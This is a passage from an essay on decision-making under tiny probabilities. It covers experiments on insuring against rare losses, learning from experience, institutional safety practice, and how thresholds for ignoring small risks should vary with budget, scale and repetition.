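In practice, the two kinds of limit often occur together. Suppose engineers are estimating the chance of a serious accident at a new kind of plant. They know of 200 ways an accident could start but have had time to study only 50, and one of those 50 depends on a valve that has been in use for just a year. More engineers could study the other 150 with the information they already have. But to find out how often the valve fails, they would have to test it or wait for a longer record of its use.

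## How people and organisations treat rare events

People may not round tiny probabilities down to zero, or may do so in the wrong cases. Insurance offers a fairly direct test of whether they round down, because someone who treats an unlikely loss as impossible should pay nothing to insure against it.

### Paying nothing or paying too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) describe two experiments with real money in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*. In the first, participants bid for insurance against a $4 loss, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Their average bids were close to the expected loss except when the chance was 1%. The expected loss was then 4 cents, and the bids split between people who bid nothing and people who bid far more than that. The second experiment kept the chance at 1% and raised the loss to $40. The bids split in a similar way, and the split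 lasted through 50 rounds.

An average can hide a split like this. If half the participants bid nothing for cover worth 40 cents and the other half bid 80 cents, the average bid equals the cover's value, even though nobody bid 40 cents.

Decision costs don't explain the zero bids very well. Kunreuther and Pauly's consumer may ignore a flood because finding out its probability takes money or effort, but these participants faced a simple gamble with known odds. It is less surprising that practice didn't change their minds, because with a 1% chance of loss in each round, there is about a 60% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a loss. Many who bid nothing would therefore never have had reason to regret it.

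*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities in which the same two groups appeared. This suggests that people weren't careless just because $40 is not much money. Many participants didn't want to pay anything for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability ambiguous instead of giving it exactly, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

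This counts against explaining the refusals by the resolution of evidence. If people rounded down because they couldn't tell one tiny probability from another, they should have done it more often when the probability was vague, but they did it less often. The result doesn't refute Clatterbuck's defence, which is about whether rounding down is permissible rather than why people do it, but it suggests that her reason isn't what motivates most people.

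*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The paper discusses two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Or each extra dollar of loss may hurt less than the one before, so that losing $100,000 feels less than a hundred times as bad as losing $1,000. Someone who feels this way would rather risk the large loss than pay a fair premium.

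Neither explanation covers the people who overpay. A threshold may describe the people who bid zero, but it would have to be a high one, since they ignored a chance of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold.

### Learning about rare events from experience

People who buy insurance in a laboratory know the odds, but elsewhere they often have only their own experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 in 14,000 children. A parent reads this figure and worries. The doctor knows the figure too, but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one. The parent and doctor may therefore disagree about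 the vaccine even though they accept the same statistics.

Hertwig and colleagues tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of gambles that stated every outcome and its probability. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one for a single draw that counted. Each point was worth 2 cents. Each student faced three of the six pairs of gambles, so 25 students in each group faced each pair.

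| Gamble and alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The people who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less. They were more willing to risk the rare large loss and less interested in the rare large win. In the third row, the rare event is the 20% chance of winning nothing, which bothered them much less than it bothered the readers. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

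The students drew a median of only 15 times from the two buttons combined. Eighteen of the 25 students given the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the prize. Small samples usually contain too few rare events, and across the problems 78% of the students met the rare event less often than its probability would suggest. This affected their choices. When the rare event was bad, students who had met it less often than expected picked the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had met it at least as often as expected. Students also seemed to rely more on their later draws, since the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. This would reduce the influence of rare events, which are less likely than common ones to have happened recently.

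Most of this neglect comes from not knowing that the rare outcome exists, rather than from rounding its probability down to zero. A student who presses a button seven times and sees only zeros doesn't know that there is anything to ignore. Lowering the threshold below which she ignores probabilities wouldn't correct her mistake. She needs more draws, or someone to tell her the odds.

Later work has also found the effect, but it is usually smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 datasets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling. They compared these with about 31,000 choices by 2,208 people who had read the odds. On a measure similar to the original one, the groups differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when one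 of the options was safe, and nearly disappeared when both were risky. People who could stop sampling whenever they liked typically made 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue against a suggestion they attribute to Fox and Hadar, that small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when deciding from experience. Only the underweighting that remains after correcting for small samples could be a shortcut, because the rest comes from not knowing how often the events occur.

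Wulff and colleagues examined choices in which the frequencies people saw happened to fall within a tenth of the true probability. In five of the six problems with enough data to examine closely, people still chose as if the rare event mattered less than it did to those who read the odds. But in *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues reanalysed two earlier data sets, ran three new experiments, and found that the difference reversed once they controlled for sampling biases. The kind of problem may explain some of the disagreement, since Glöckner and colleagues supplied many of the choices between two risky options in Wulff and colleagues' meta-analysis. There is therefore strong evidence that people miss rare events, but much weaker evidence that they discount the ones they have seen often enough.

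"Rare" is also a broad term in these experiments. Hertwig and colleagues applied it to any event with a probability of 20% or less, and admitted that the cutoff was somewhat arbitrary. A similar experiment with a few dozen draws per person couldn't test how people treat a one-in-a-million event. But the problem of small samples certainly gets worse as events get rarer. Someone who draws 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing an event with a probability of 10%, but only a 0.2% chance of seeing one with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

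### When a few imagined outcomes are enough

People can also sample in their heads. Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. She could imagine one way the traffic might turn out and take whichever route would be faster in that case. If likelier traffic patterns come to mind more often, each one she imagines is a sample from her beliefs. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many such samples a person should take when each one uses up time.

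A person needs to imagine very few possible outcomes before making a decision. Suppose a driver must choose between a tunnel and a bridge, and there is a 70% chance that the tunnel is faster. An ideal reasoner always takes the tunnel and is right 70% of the time. If the driver imagines one outcome and takes whichever route is faster in it, she chooses the tunnel in 70% of cases and the bridge in the rest, so she is right 58% of the time. If she imagines three outcomes and goes with the majority, she is right about 61% of the time, a gain of only about three percentage points for three times as much thought.

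Time spent on one decision also leaves less for others. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, acting takes one second, and each correct choice pays $1 with no penalty for errors. If she guesses every time, she can make 100 choices and expect $50. If she spends a second imagining an outcome before each choice, she can make only 50 choices and earn at most $50. Vul and colleagues find that when an error costs as much as a correct choice earns, imagining a single outcome before each choice is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining an outcome.

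People seem to think more when more depends on the answer, which is sensible. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 earlier studies in which participants predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People behaved as if they took more samples in the studies where choosing well was worth more, with a correlation of 0.61. This evidence is limited because it compares different studies, the stakes were only cents, and the number of samples is inferred from people's choices. The button-pressing experiments offer some support. In one that Wulff and colleagues list, multiplying the rewards by ten raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33, but across their whole collection, paying people made no clear difference to how much they sampled.

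The model seems to support rounding tiny probabilities down to zero, but it assumes that every choice is either right or wrong and that all wrong choices are equally bad. A driver who imagines three outcomes has only a 0.3% chance of thinking of one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so she ignores nearly all rare events without trying, and in the model this is a good use of her time. The assumption fits a mistake like taking the slower route to the airport, but not one like driving onto a bridge that collapses. Vul and colleagues themselves mention advice from statisticians that 100 samples are often enough for a reasonable estimate, but that 2,500 or more may be necessary to avoid discounting rare events.

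### When disasters should come to mind more often than they happen

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, also assume that imagining outcomes takes time, but they allow some outcomes to be enormously worse than others. In one of their examples, a player considering Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver has a five in six chance of a thrill worth 1 and a one in six chance of a death worth minus a billion. Someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability must imagine 51 of them to have at least a 99.99% chance of declining to play.

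People who judge a risk by sampling possible outcomes decide far worse when the disaster is less likely. Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet has a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth minus a billion, and otherwise makes almost no difference. The expected value of the ride is about −1,000, so the rider should refuse. But she would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of thinking of the disaster. With any realistic number of samples, she will nearly always ride.

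Lieder and colleagues argue that she should instead imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen, and then correct for having done so. Their formula for how often to imagine an outcome o is

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − EU|,

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) is how much better or worse off the action makes her if o happens, and EU is the action's expected utility. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". An outcome gets extra attention the further it lies from what she should expect on average.

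In a simplified version of the motorcycle example, the ride has two possible outcomes, the disaster and an ordinary trip worth 1. The disaster has a probability of one in a million, but its value is about a billion away from the average, so the product of the two is about 1,000. The ordinary trip is almost certain and its value is about 1,000 away from the average, so its product is also about 1,000. Because the products are about equal, the rider should imagine the disaster half the time. When she works out the expected value, she then gives each imagined disaster a tiny weight, to correct for imagining it 500,000 times as often as its probability warrants.

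Suppose she imagines ten trips in this way. If between one and nine of them end in disaster, her estimate falls between about −110 and −9,000. This is very rough, since the true value is −1,000, but it leads her to the right decision, which is not to ride. She decides wrongly only if all ten imagined trips are ordinary, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If she drew the ten trips at their true frequency, she would decide wrongly 99.999% of the time.

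People can't follow the formula exactly, because it contains the expected utility that the rider is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory provides a substitute. In their model, an experience leaves a stronger trace the further it is from what the person is used to. If a gambler has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once, the win may come to mind about as easily as all the losses together. This makes people overestimate how common extreme events are. Psychologists usually regard this bias as irrational, but in the model it is a side effect of using a small amount of thought well.

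Both models start from the same limitation but reach very different conclusions, because Vul and colleagues ask how many outcomes to consider when all mistakes are equally bad, while Lieder and colleagues ask which outcomes to consider when one mistake could be ruinous. The first model seems good enough for choosing a route to the airport, but the second is the better guide for decisions about rare catastrophes.

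This weakens the argument that limited reasoners should ignore small probabilities because they can't think about everything. They do have to leave some outcomes out, but on Lieder and colleagues' account these should be the ones for which probability multiplied by stakes is small, not simply the least probable ones. A reasoner can ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a spoiled picnic but should still consider the same chance of death. Like the threshold based on decision costs, this rule doesn't support a single probability threshold for all decisions.

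The model has weaknesses as a guide to what people should do. It doesn't help against Pascal's mugger, whose promise is as extreme as an outcome can be. If Pascal considers only the mugger's reward and the loss of his wallet, then under the model he should spend about half his thoughts on the reward, and he will usually conclude that he ought to pay. The correction also requires him to know the probability. Someone who can't tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion will picture a disaster vividly without a good idea of how much to discount it.

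Perhaps people who pay far too much for insurance are in roughly this position, while those who buy none never really think about the loss. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why people respond so differently to the same small probability.

### Safety work on one-in-a-million risks

The participants in these experiments were individuals without an organisation's records or procedures. Organisations still depend on people who learn about risks in these ways. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) notes that the success of institutional measures against a risk depends partly on how individuals learn about it. But an organisation can require its staff to prepare for events that none of them has seen.

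Aviation is the best-known example. Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates that jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners have more than one engine so that they can land safely if one stops, pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. Lewis estimates that, with these precautions, engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than 1 in a million flights. Each precaution probably prevents very little, and a pilot who skipped the training would usually come to no harm.

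On Lewis's figure, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has only about a 5% chance of having an engine fail. If pilots learned only from their own flights, most would never experience a failure, like the students who pressed the button seven times and saw only zeros. Simulators provide that experience by making engines fail far more often than they do in the air, which is similar to what Lieder and colleagues recommend for imagined outcomes. Because the training is compulsory, the airline doesn't have to rely on pilots remembering or worrying about engine failures.

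Lewis describes building safety in similar terms. He thinks collapses may happen about once per million building-years, or less often, because buildings are carefully designed, constructed, maintained and inspected. One sloppy inspection is very unlikely to cause a disaster, yet people praise thorough inspectors and don't accuse them of falling for Pascal's mugging.

These cases are weaker evidence about rare events than they first appear. A risk of 1 in a million per flight is tiny for a passenger, but an industry with 10 million flights a year would have about ten crashes annually. Accidents and near misses are therefore common enough for aviation authorities to count them, find out what caused them, and see whether a new precaution helps.

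Asteroids are a better test. Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and with only one Earth, the risk can't be added up over many cases. Astronomers have nevertheless spent decades looking for dangerous asteroids, and space agencies have recently tested a way of deflecting them. So institutions sometimes act on a very small probability even when they can't expect to see the event. This may be easier with asteroids because the mechanism is well understood and telescopes can show whether a particular asteroid is on its way.

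Other institutions ignore risks of about the same size, as the American regulators Adler describes do with some cancer risks. Lewis chose his examples to show that taking remote risks seriously can be sensible, so they come from fields known for doing it. They show that organisations can overcome their members' small samples and patchy attention when they have pooled records, compulsory training, or a clear account of how the disaster would happen. But showing that organisations usually handle rare events better than individuals would require comparing the two on similar risks, which neither these experiments nor Lewis's examples do.

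How people and organisations behave also can't settle how they should behave. The zero bids for insurance don't make 1 in 100 a reasonable threshold, and the very high bids don't show that a fair price would have been too low. Lewis's argument has more force because he appeals to practices that most people approve of on reflection. Even so, he accepts that some of the precautions may be excessive. Perhaps slightly laxer airline safety would save enough money to justify an extra disaster or two a year. But he argues that one would have to show this by comparing costs and benefits, not merely by pointing out that the risks are small.

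He first suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is at least 1 in a million. He then decides that this is too strict, because dividing a risk finely enough can make it look negligible, as listing a pandemic by the hour did. He roughly estimates that failing to look both ways adds about 8 in a million to the risk of injury each time someone crosses a road. Someone who crosses once a day for 60 years without looking would have about a 16% chance of being hit. So he proposes that the risk need only reach 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

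Judging by common practice, Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds are much too high for engineers and astronomers. But Lewis leaves open whether to treat probabilities like 1 in 10^60 differently, and Monton's threshold is far lower, so he could approve of every precaution on Lewis's list.

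## How the threshold should change with resources and scale

An airline can train every pilot for an engine failure that most of them will never face, but a passenger couldn't arrange that training. Whether institutions in general should round fewer small probabilities down to zero than individuals do depends on which difference between them matters. An institution usually has more money for analysis, is accountable for more people's losses and makes more decisions, and each of these can change the threshold. It also usually has larger effects on the world, which don't change the threshold but mean that the institution more often faces probabilities above it.

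### A larger budget for analysis

Suppose an agency has a long list of hazards. The most likely has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the next 1 in 200, the next 1 in 300, and so on. Each would cost $10,000 to study, and a study would prevent $100 million of losses if the hazard occurred. The agency ranks the hazards by expected gain per dollar of analysis and works down the list until the money runs out. Studying the top hazard has an expected gain of 1/100 × $100 million, or $1 million, which is $100 per dollar spent. For the next hazard, the gain is $50 per dollar.

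| Budget | Hazards worth studying that it can afford | Least likely of these | Expected gain per dollar on the last study |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5 | 1 in 500 | $20 |
| $500,000 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | $2 |
| $1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 |
| $10 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 |

With $50,000, the agency has to ignore every hazard less likely than 1 in 500, including dozens that would be worth the cost of studying. With $1 million it can study those too, and its threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. More money shouldn't lower the threshold any further, because studying the next hazard would cost $10,000 and save slightly less than that on average. An agency with $10 million should therefore keep the same threshold and spend the rest on something else.

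The stopping point is c/(rL), the threshold based on decision costs, where c is the cost of a study, L the possible loss and r the share of the loss that someone could prevent by acting. An agency that is short of money has a higher threshold:

threshold = λ × c/(rL),

where λ is the expected gain per dollar from the last study it can afford. With $50,000, λ is 20, and the threshold is 20 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 500. A larger budget brings λ down towards 1 but not below it. So a bigger budget lowers the threshold only for those who can't already afford every study worth doing.

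The ranking also doesn't always put the most likely hazards first. If another hazard has only a 1 in 100,000 chance but a study of it could prevent a loss of $10 billion, the expected gain is $10 per dollar of analysis. An agency with $500,000 should study it before a hazard with a 1 in 2,000 chance of the usual loss, where the expected gain is only $5 per dollar. The budget sets a minimum expected gain per dollar, which amounts to a single probability threshold only when all the hazards have the same stakes and cost the same to study.

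### Answering for more people's losses

A government's threshold needn't be much lower than a private person's, even though the government is much richer and answers for much larger losses. Suppose a government is considering a $1 million study of a possible $1 trillion loss, of which it could prevent 1%. Then rL is $10 billion, and the threshold is $1 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 10,000. The person who could spend an afternoon, worth $50 to her, looking into a $100,000 loss, half of it preventable, had a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The government's possible loss is 10 million times larger than hers, but its threshold is only ten times lower, because its study costs 20,000 times as much and the share of the loss it could prevent is 50 times smaller.

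Small changes in the government's situation would remove the difference or reverse it.

| Cost of the study | Share of the $1 trillion it could prevent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 1 in 500,000 |
| $1 million | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 million | 1% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the government should ignore a probability that a householder with a spare afternoon should look into. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on wealth alone. A rich institution that can do very little about a catastrophe may have less reason to study it than a poorer one that could prevent half of it.

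Higher stakes lower the threshold most when one study serves many people. Suppose 10,000 households each face the same kind of $100,000 loss, half of it preventable. If a council can examine the problem once for everyone at a cost of $5,000, then rL is $500 million and the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than for a household acting alone. But if someone has to inspect every house separately at $50 each, the total cost is $500,000 and the threshold is 1 in 1,000 again. Adding up everybody's losses lowers the threshold only when the households can share the cost of investigating.

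The cancer cut-offs that Adler describes leave out the number of people affected. A pollutant that adds a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million per person would be expected to cause 0.001 cancers among 1,000 people, but 300 among 300 million. An agency responsible for everyone's health has far more reason to study the pollutant in the second case, even though a cut-off based on individual risk gives the same result in both.

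These cut-offs also differ between agencies. OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, does not regulate a carcinogen if the lifetime risk to a worker exposed for an entire career is substantially below 1 in 1,000, while the Food and Drug Administration limits a heavy consumer's risk from a licensed carcinogenic food additive to 1 in a million. Fewer people work with a given chemical than eat a given additive, which would justify a higher cut-off for workers. But a test based on one person's risk doesn't count how many people are exposed, so it can't ensure that the difference is the right size.

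### Making the same kind of decision many times

As in Chappell's missile example, a very unlikely event becomes likely if there are enough independent chances for it to happen. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is 1 in a billion, this gives:

| Number of independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
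| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 5 billion | 99.3% |

The same arithmetic applies to disasters. An agency that issues 5,000 licences, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster, has about a 39% chance of at least one. Buffon's threshold is also 1 in 10,000, so if each licence is slightly safer than that, an agency using his threshold will treat every licence as perfectly safe. To keep the total chance of an ignored disaster below about 1%, it would need a threshold of roughly 1 in 500,000 for each licence.

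However, issuing many licences doesn't automatically make it worthwhile to study each one. If every licence needs its own study, issuing 5,000 of them multiplies both the expected losses and the cost of the studies by 5,000, so c/(rL) stays the same. The threshold falls if the agency can reuse its work. A $1 million computer model, for example, costs $10,000 per licence if the agency uses it for a hundred.

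Repetition also weakens Monton's argument for rounding down, which is that a person with only one life has little reason to care about averages over more gambles than she could ever play. Someone who faces ten independent 1 in 10,000 chances in her life will probably never see one come up. An agency that faces 50,000 of them has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one, so it can't dismiss them as things that won't happen in its lifetime. Monton's own threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is low enough to avoid this problem, since even a billion independent chances that small add up to only about 1 in 2 million.

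### Larger effects mean larger probabilities

Some philosophers who worry about tiny probabilities think the problem is mainly one for individuals. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. They admit that their argument may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and consider this one of the most plausible ways it could fail. But they think the probabilities may not be so tiny for society as a whole, and suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. By comparison, cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt to reduce that risk.

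At the same rate, Greaves and MacAskill say, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. (They suppose that the 1 in 100,000 reduction costs $10 billion, so the figure should be 1 in 100 billion.) They doubt that people would think it reasonable to take everyday precautions against risks this small. The closest example they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about 1 in a billion, but they suspect people wear one for other reasons.

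All of this is consistent with a society and a donor having the same threshold. If both ignore probabilities below 1 in a million, the society should consider the $1 billion programme and the donor should ignore her own contribution to it, because the society spends 100,000 times as much and so acts on a larger probability. Someone who says that governments should take unlikely catastrophes more seriously than private people do may mean only that governments spend enough to act on larger probabilities, and could consistently hold that the same threshold applies to everyone.

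The comparison also depends heavily on the threshold. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 but below Buffon's, so on Buffon's view even the society should ignore it. Monton's threshold is so low that some individual donations have a high enough chance of making a difference to exceed it. Kosonen estimates how much a $10,000 donation would reduce the risk of human extinction from different sources.

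| What the $10,000 supports | Reduction in the risk | Above Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33 quadrillion | No |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | Yes |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | Yes |

A donor would also reach Monton's threshold by giving about $165,000 to asteroid detection. All of these figures are rough. The one for AI safety depends on assuming, without measurements, that there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe within a century and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that chance.

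*In Defense of Timidity*, which defends ignoring tiny probabilities, agrees with Greaves and MacAskill about societies. It argues that individuals may decline to prioritize the far future because their own chance of affecting it is too small, but that affluent societies don't have this excuse. It proposes a range instead of a single threshold. In its example, the threshold starts at 1 in a trillion but can move between 1 in a billion and 1 in a quadrillion when two options are close to the threshold or when one offers far more than the other. The threshold depends on the options, and a society doesn't get a lower one because it has more resources. By Kosonen's figures, though, a threshold of 1 in a trillion would excuse a donor from pandemic prevention but not from AI safety, so the difference between individuals and societies isn't as sharp as the paper assumes for simplicity.

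### When every contribution is negligible on its own

A society's $1 billion may consist of 100,000 donations of $10,000. If every donor decides not to give because she thinks her own contribution is too small to matter, the society never raises the money. Kosonen regards this as a serious problem for anyone who ignores small chances of making a difference.

In her main example, which is much like Chappell's, every operator of an unreliable defence system ignores her own tiny chance of stopping an asteroid, and it hits the Earth. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas, because each person does better by a theory's standards, but the group does worse by those same standards. The operators could all be perfectly altruistic and agree about everything, whereas in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma the cause is selfishness.

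Someone who rounds tiny probabilities down to zero can't use the usual argument for voting, which multiplies the small chance of deciding an election by the large benefit to the millions of people it affects. Kosonen concludes that such a person must consider whether everyone's choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. One way to do this is to lower the threshold until no such dilemma arises. Another is to keep the threshold and apply it to everyone's choices together, much as Monton and Nicholas Smith do with the choices one person makes over a lifetime.

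It is harder to say why an individual should care what the group could achieve when she controls only her own action. Kosonen collects several answers. Perhaps groups have reasons to act, even if they have never coordinated, and each member has a reason to do her part. Perhaps an action can help bring about a result that didn't depend on it, as a vote can help elect a candidate who wins by thousands. A rule-consequentialist, who follows the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, would presumably accept a rule of firing at asteroids. And under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news, and an operator who fires gets evidence that similar operators are firing too.

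Each answer has drawbacks. The evidential one works only if the operators are similar enough for one person's choice to be evidence of what the others will choose. And if other people's choices matter, someone has to decide which people to count. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading for many planets, with one unreliable defence system on each. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only themselves, nobody fires and no planet survives. If they count everyone, then whether to defend the Earth depends on how many distant aliens are in the same position. It is strange for the decision to depend on that number, and impossible to find out what it is. If the universe contains enough agents, there might also be hardly any small probabilities left to ignore.

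Kosonen leaves these questions open because she thinks her conclusion about the far future holds either way. If people should judge such choices together, then donors together have a large enough chance of preventing a catastrophe to matter. If they shouldn't, then ignoring small chances leads to disaster in the asteroid case, which makes it much less plausible as a theory. That failure counts more against a rule for ideal agents than against a shortcut, because a shortcut that fails when many people use it at once could still work well for private decisions, with an exception for joint projects.

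An institution can often avoid the problem. A government that controls all the defence systems faces one decision, whether to fire them all, and firing them has a large chance of saving the Earth. It would go wrong only if it divided that decision up, for example by asking each department to justify its own missile. But many institutions are one contributor among many. If a hundred governments could each provide a hundredth of a global defence, each is in much the same position as a donor, though the numbers are larger.

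### When all the attempts depend on one fact

Judging choices together doesn't strengthen the case for paying Pascal's mugger. Kosonen considers a googolplex of people who each receive the mugger's offer. Even if all of them pay, the probability that anyone gets the thousand quadrillion happy days stays tiny, because every payment depends on whether the same mugger has magical powers. If the probability that one payment brings the reward is 1 in 10 quadrillion, as Pascal estimates, the probability that at least one of a billion payments does is about the same. With a billion independent muggers, by contrast, the chance that at least one was honest would be about 1 in 10 million.

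Most real projects lie somewhere between the missiles and the mugger. Suppose that Chappell's billion missiles all share an untested guidance system. The system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and if it does, each missile has a 1 in a million chance of hitting. A single missile still has a 1 in a billion chance of hitting, as before. But firing all of them now has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success instead of 63%, because every missile misses if the guidance system fails.

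An institution that makes thousands of decisions may therefore have far fewer independent chances than it appears to. A foundation that makes 1,000 grants based on the same doubtful theory has in effect made one large bet. Wilkinson points out that how the world fares depends on countless separate decisions by different people, so if everyone maximised expected value, even fanatical choices would eventually produce good results. Kosonen adds that this holds only if the probabilities are sufficiently independent. The foundation could make its bets more independent by supporting projects that rest on different theories, even if each grant then looked slightly less promising.

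### A wider search finds more mistakes

An institution also has reason not to lower its threshold as far as its budget allows. The more possibilities it examines, the more likely it is that the ones that look most important look that way only because it misjudged them.

James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, because an option is more likely to come out on top if its estimate is too high. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. A 2007 correction to some of the paper's simulated figures did not change this finding.

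The problem grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, drawing on a textbook by Russell and Norvig, reports that if all the options are equally good, the highest estimate will be too high on average by about 0.85 of a typical error with three options and about two typical errors with 30.

For very small probabilities, a typical error can be a factor of ten or more. Suppose a number of hazards each have a true probability of 1 in a billion, and an agency's estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten, with errors that follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten. The agency looks for the hazard with the highest estimate.

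| Hazards examined | Typical estimate for the most likely-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 3 | about 1 in 140 million |
| 30 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 600,000 |

With a threshold of 1 in a million, an agency that examined three hazards would probably ignore all of them. An agency that examined 1,000 would probably estimate that one was above the threshold and spend money on it, even though it was no more dangerous than the others.

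The curse also favours the options we know least about. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 projects. Half are "grounded", with fairly accurate estimates, and half are "speculative", with errors four times as large. The two kinds are equally good on average. In 10,000 runs, a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. The evaluator would have saved nearly twice as many lives by funding the grounded project with the highest estimate.

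Smith and Winkler propose pulling weak estimates towards a prior, as Karnofsky also recommends. This is a better remedy than a threshold, although a threshold might also help because possibilities with tiny probabilities are usually speculative. In titotal's simulation, the correction means multiplying the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The evaluator then does better than with either kind of project alone, and still chooses a speculative one about 10% of the time. Ignoring all speculative projects would have meant missing those good enough to win after the correction.

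The remedy works so well because titotal knows how much the projects really differ and how large the errors are. A real institution has to guess both from estimates that mix them. Errors may also be correlated, which makes the curse weaker, or occasionally enormous, which makes it stronger. GiveWell doesn't correct for the curse explicitly, but it already multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment. It also thinks the scrutiny it gives its top choices reduces the curse. titotal is not fully convinced, since one project can still be much more uncertain than another that received the same scrutiny.

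A larger institution should therefore probably not spend its whole budget on examining more hazards. In the table, the agency that examined 1,000 hazards could take the ten that looked most likely and have a separate team estimate them again without seeing the first results. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, most of the ten estimates will fall back towards 1 in a billion. This takes much less work than studying all 1,000 twice, but a private person who barely has the resources for one estimate can't do it at all.

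### Muggers, directors and discretion

An institution known to take small probabilities seriously will hear about more of them. Suppose a foundation receives 100 proposals a year for preventing catastrophes, of which five are sound. It announces that it will examine any proposal with high enough stakes, however unlikely it sounds. The next year it receives 10,000, of which ten are sound. The chance that a given proposal is sound has fallen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. If each costs $1,000 to examine, the foundation has spent an extra $9.9 million to find five more sound proposals, or about $2 million for each.

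That may still be good value if a sound proposal is worth enough. But the foundation can't use last year's probabilities to work this out, because its own announcement has changed them. A dishonest applicant can also get more money from a rich foundation than from Pascal, who had only 10 livres, and so can justify spending more on a much more convincing story. The foundation should therefore be less impressed by a convincing story than Pascal would be. One protection is to choose which risks to study from its own list instead of waiting for applicants to suggest them, since applicants then can't profit by inventing risks.

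Money also buys some kinds of thinking more easily than others. An institution can hire a hundred analysts, but it still has one director, and she can't read a hundred reports a week. Suppose an analyst's report on a remote risk costs $1,000, and the director needs an hour to decide what to do about it. If that hour would be worth $50,000 spent on another problem, the decision costs $51,000 in total. Cutting the cost of the report to $100 would reduce that total by less than 2%. Such an institution may have a surprisingly high threshold for anything that needs the director's attention, and could lower it most effectively by letting someone else decide.

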